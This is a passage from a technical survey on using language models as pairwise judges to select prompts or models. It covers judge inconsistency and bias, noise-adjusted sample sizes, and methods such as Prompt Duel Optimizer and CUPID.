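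Asking GPT-4-Turbo in both orders produced 17 to 44 percent fewer inconsistencies than choosing one order at random, but asking GPT-3.5-Turbo in both orders produced slightly more. Having GPT-4-Turbo reason before answering made it less sensitive to order but raised the number of inconsistent instructions from 68 to 153.

AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rate against a single baseline model. When Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20 percent of the models kept the same rank throughout, and pairs of rankings agreed on an average of 61 percent of places. Chance explains some of this, since a win rate over 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points and some neighboring models are closer than that. A developer who compares every new configuration only with the current one faces the same problem, because the results show which configurations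 beat the current one but may not show which of those is best.

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small models judge which of two households was more vulnerable to homelessness, or which of two emergency patients to see first. They measured consistency as one minus the ratio of three-case cycles to the largest number possible. The scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, so roughly 2 to 5 percent of groups of three cases formed a cycle.

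A judge can be repeatable without being consistent. On the data about families, Qwen had a lower consistency score than Llama (0.79 versus 0.87), but its rankings from two separate runs agreed more closely than Llama's did.

The share of trios that formed cycles stayed about the same as the number of cases grew. Pokharel and colleagues take this as evidence that the judges' errors don't follow a Bradley–Terry pattern, in which distant candidates are easy to tell apart. However, they drew the smaller sets of cases at random from the full set. A random trio is equally likely to be a cycle in a smaller set as in the full set, so the expected share would stay constant for any judge.

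### Why there can still be a Condorcet winner

In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), Gharat and colleagues report that their Chatbot Arena datasets have Condorcet winners. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beats every other model.

This is compatible with the inconsistencies above, because a Condorcet winner depends on win probabilities averaged over many prompts. Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the average win rates of their 20 models. A cycle appeared only when they used a single judgment in a random order for each instruction.

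Suppose a judge's preferences form a cycle on 8 percent of prompts, and C beats A on all of them. A still beats C overall if it wins more than 54.3 percent of the other prompts, so the cycles change the result only when A and C are close on those other prompts.

Single judgments can also form cycles by chance. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 80 percent of the time, one judgment of each pair produces a cycle 16 percent of the time, even though the true order is clear. A cycle rate of 2 to 5 percent is therefore not evidence that the win probabilities themselves form cycles. Cycles among weaker candidates also don't matter, as long as one candidate beats them all.

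The Arena result may not hold for a developer's own configurations, because GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the models were similar, and two versions of a prompt are usually more alike than two companies' models.

### What the judge's errors cost

A guarantee from preference data covers what the judge prefers, which may differ from the quality the developer wants. The simplest case is a judge that knows the right answer but reports the opposite at random with probability e. If A deserves to win with probability p, the judge chooses it with probability p′, where

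p′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2).

If errors flip each judgment with probability e, the gap between the win rate and 50 percent is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so the number of judgments needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². If e is 0.2, a 55 percent win rate becomes 53 percent and the developer needs about 2.8 times as many judgments. The best candidate stays the same as long as e is below one half and the same for every pair.

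*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two judges chose the correct answer when two prompts led to different answers on reasoning problems. The last column treats every error as a random flip.

| Judge | Task | Accuracy | Judgments needed, relative to a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Geometric | 59% | 31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Web of Lies | 85% | 2.0 |
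| Llama 3.3 70B | Tracking-7 | 89% | 1.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Geometric | 87% | 1.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Web of Lies | 99% | 1.04 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Tracking-7 | 98% | 1.09 |

On Geometric, Claude would be the cheaper judge even if each of its judgments cost 16 times as much as one of Llama's.

Collecting more judgments doesn't correct errors that favor one configuration. Suppose a judge comparing configurations A and B is wrong 10 percent of the time when A's answer is better and 30 percent of the time when B's is better, perhaps because A writes more fluently. If the two are better equally often, the judge is wrong 20 percent of the time overall but chooses A in 60 percent of comparisons. If B's answer is better 55 percent of the time, the judge still chooses A 57 percent of the time. A fixed-confidence procedure would then almost certainly select A, and its guarantee would hold,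 because the guarantee only covers which configuration the judge chooses more often.

Consistency checks can't detect a judge that is biased in a perfectly consistent way, a limitation Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge in their measure. For example, a judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle.

The developer can check the judge for bias by having people judge a sample of the same comparisons, then calculating the judge's error rate separately for cases where people prefer A and cases where they prefer B. In the example, these rates are 10 and 30 percent, so the true rate at which people prefer A is (0.57 − 0.30)/0.60, or 45 percent. The sample must be large enough to estimate error rates precisely. If the judge agrees with people on 80 of 100 comparisons, its overall error rate could easily be anywhere from 12 to 28 percent, so it could need from 1.7 to 5.2 times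 as many judgments as a perfect judge.

### Order, ties and repeated prompts

Randomizing the order of the answers turns position bias into noise. Suppose that position alone decides 40 percent of comparisons and that A wins 55 percent of the rest. With random order, A wins 53 percent overall. The developer can instead ask in both orders and give each configuration half a win when the two judgments conflict. The average is still 53 percent but varies less, so the developer needs about 40 percent fewer prompts, though about 20 percent more judgments because each prompt takes two. Asking in both orders makes most sense when generating the answers costs more than judging them.

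The developer can also count a tie declared by the judge as half a win. Dropping ties would instead measure the win rate only on prompts with a winner. A configuration that ties with C on 99 percent of prompts and wins the rest would then score 100 percent against C, which could distort its Borda score. Xu and colleagues conclude that allowing the judge to declare ties makes inconsistency more likely, but their counts are mixed. When the judge reasoned before each judgment, allowing ties raised the number of inconsistent instructions from 47 to 92 without the tie range, but lowered it from 153 to 144 with the tie range.

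Reusing prompts can break a procedure's guarantee, because most procedures assume judgments are independent. Suppose a developer has 50 prompts and gets two judgments on each, with new outputs every time. If the two judgments on a prompt have a correlation of 0.8, the 100 judgments give about as much information as 56 independent ones. A procedure that counts them as 100 is likely to stop too soon. The developer can use a new prompt for every judgment, or average the judgments on each prompt and treat the average as one result. Using the same prompts for different pairs of configurations does less harm, because a Bonferroni split of delta holds however the errors in different pairs are related.

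Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 20 percent of prompts, their majority is wrong on about 10 percent when their errors are independent, but still on 20 percent when they are all wrong on the same prompts. Even with independent errors, three votes on one prompt provide less information than one vote on each of three prompts.

People may also disagree because they want different things. Suppose that beginners prefer A 60 percent of the time and experts prefer B 70 percent of the time. A panel with 70 percent beginners prefers A 51 percent of the time, while an evenly split panel prefers B 55 percent of the time. A guarantee applies to the mix of judges the developer sampled, so the panel should resemble the eventual users.

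### Prompt Duel Optimizer

Wu and colleagues built Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO) to find a good prompt without reference answers. It looks for a Copeland winner, the prompt that beats the most others, so it doesn't need a Condorcet winner to exist.

PDO chooses pairs of prompts by Double Thompson Sampling, which combines random draws from the posterior with confidence limits. It first keeps the prompts that could still plausibly beat the most opponents. It draws a win probability for each of their pairings and picks the prompt that wins the most pairings in that draw. It then picks an opponent from the prompts that the first hasn't clearly beaten, by drawing again and taking the one with the highest drawn chance of beating the first. The judge compares the two prompts' outputs. PDO also periodically drops the weakest prompts and adds variations on the strongest.

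The main tests on reasoning problems started with 20 prompts and ran for 30 rounds of 25 duels, or about four duels for each of the original 190 pairs. On 13 of 16 tasks, PDO found a more accurate prompt than the other methods that don't use reference answers. On Web of Lies, its prompts averaged 94.2 percent accuracy, compared with 86.1 percent for the next best method. Some other differences were tiny, such as 74.4 versus 73.9 percent on a logic task.

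Much of the remaining loss came from the judge. On Geometric, the prompts PDO selected averaged 59.8 percent, but the average rose to 71.2 percent when Wu and colleagues used reference answers to select from the same prompts.

The choice of pairs mattered less on open-ended questions. In tests with 50 initial prompts, Double Thompson Sampling beat random pairing after 15 rounds by only 0.04 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale. In the main tests on these questions, Llama 3.3 was both the judge during the search and the grader at the end, which could have favored PDO. Four other models, however, also graded PDO's prompts higher than those of a competing method. Ten people agreed with Llama's grades 87 percent of the time on average, but this check covered only 20 examples.

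The known guarantee for Double Thompson Sampling limits cumulative regret, the total loss from comparing prompts that aren't Copeland winners. For K prompts and T comparisons, that loss grows no faster than K² ln T. The guarantee doesn't give the probability that PDO returns the best prompt, and it applies to a fixed set of prompts, whereas PDO keeps adding new ones.

### CUPID

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) presents CUPID, which chooses a model for one user or application and so avoids averaging over people who want different things. The user sets limits on the number of rounds and the cost. In each round, the user enters a prompt, compares answers from two models, and can add a comment such as "I need a cheap model."

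CUPID assumes that the user's preferences combine several hidden objectives. It estimates how useful each model is for each objective and how much weight the user gives to each objective. A model's score is its estimated usefulness plus a bonus for uncertainty, which makes CUPID more likely to try models it has little data on. CUPID raises the scores of models that fit the user's comment and lowers the scores of expensive models, by more if spending is ahead of schedule. It also penalizes models that it has shown often in recent rounds. It then shows the user the two models with the highest scores.

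In 20 simulated runs with 25 OpenAI models, CUPID found a suitable model every time. The simplest competing method, which mostly picks the current favorite and occasionally tries another model at random, succeeded in 80 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the type of user. Twenty successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true success rate of 86 percent. The simulated user was a language model that compared specifications such as price and speed, so these runs don't show how well CUPID handles preferences between actual answers.

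A study with 51 people tested this. They used both CUPID and a method based on Chatbot Arena's, then rated the model each method had chosen, without knowing which method had chosen it. The models CUPID chose cost less and received similar or better quality ratings. CUPID's advantage was larger when people's goals were harder to state.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove a bound on regret rather than on the error probability. The bound assumes that every model's true usefulness lies within CUPID's confidence limits, and it weakens if the user's comments are misleading or the hidden objectives remain uncertain. A user who stops after ten rounds therefore has a recommendation that reflects both taste and price, but the probability that it is the best one is unknown.

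### What 600 judgments can show

Suppose a developer has four configurations and can collect 600 judgments. Dividing them equally among the six pairs gives 100 judgments per pair. The standard error of each win rate is then five percentage points, so an observed rate of 55 percent is only one standard error from a tie.

If A's true win rate against each of the others is 55 percent, and the others are evenly matched, A leads all three in only about 55 percent of such experiments. Choosing the configuration with the highest average win rate selects A more often, about 82 percent of the time, because each average uses 300 judgments. If the judge flips a fifth of its answers at random, this method selects A only about 61 percent of the time.

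Certifying that A beats each of the other three takes far more judgments. With a delta of 0.05 and the same Bonferroni split as in Bechhofer's design, each of A's win rates must be at least 2.128 standard errors above one half. An observed win rate of 55 percent reaches that level after

2.128² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 453 judgments.

That comes to about 1,360 judgments for the three pairs, even if the developer knew that A was the winner and collected no judgments on the other pairs. If A's true win rate were 55 percent in each pair, it would pass each test only about half the time, because the observed rate is as likely to fall below 55 percent as above it.

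| Judgments for each of A's three pairs | Accurate judge | Judge that flips 20% |
|---|---|---|
| An observed win at the expected rate just passes | 453 | 1,260 |
| All three tests pass 90% of the time | 1,560 | 4,330 |
| Average for a betting test that can stop at any time | 820 | 2,270 |

The expected rate is 55 percent for the accurate judge and 53 percent for the noisy one. The last row assumes the best stake for each judge.

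A developer who chose A before collecting the data and only wants to claim that A beats all three rivals doesn't need to split delta. If the claim is false, A fails to beat at least one rival, and the test against that rival has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. Without the split, the figure of 453 falls to about 271. The split is still necessary if the developer uses the same data to choose which configuration to test.

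After the 600 judgments, the developer can report that A had the highest average win rate, with the observed rates and their standard errors. The developer can't report a 5 percent error probability without assuming something about the gaps between win rates. Hoeffding's inequality gives a weaker guarantee without that assumption. For any preference matrix, if the judgments are independent, this design has at least a 95 percent chance of choosing a configuration whose average win rate is within 13.5 percentage points of the best. If the judge flips a fifth of its answers, those 13.5 points correspond to 22.5 points in the underlying preferences.

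If a fixed-confidence procedure stops and selects A, the developer can report that this judge prefers A to each of the others, according to a procedure that selects a wrong winner in at most 5 percent of runs. If the judgments run out first, the developer should report "no decision." Either report should identify the judge and the source of the prompts and explain how the developer handled order and ties, since changing any of these can change the preference matrix.

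To claim that people prefer A, the developer needs judgments from people. The developer can reduce the number needed by searching with a model judge, then having people compare only the chosen configuration with the current one on new prompts. If people prefer the chosen configuration 55 percent of the time, a betting test that stops at $20 needs about 600 human judgments on average. The test has at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving the chosen configuration, even if the model judge was biased.
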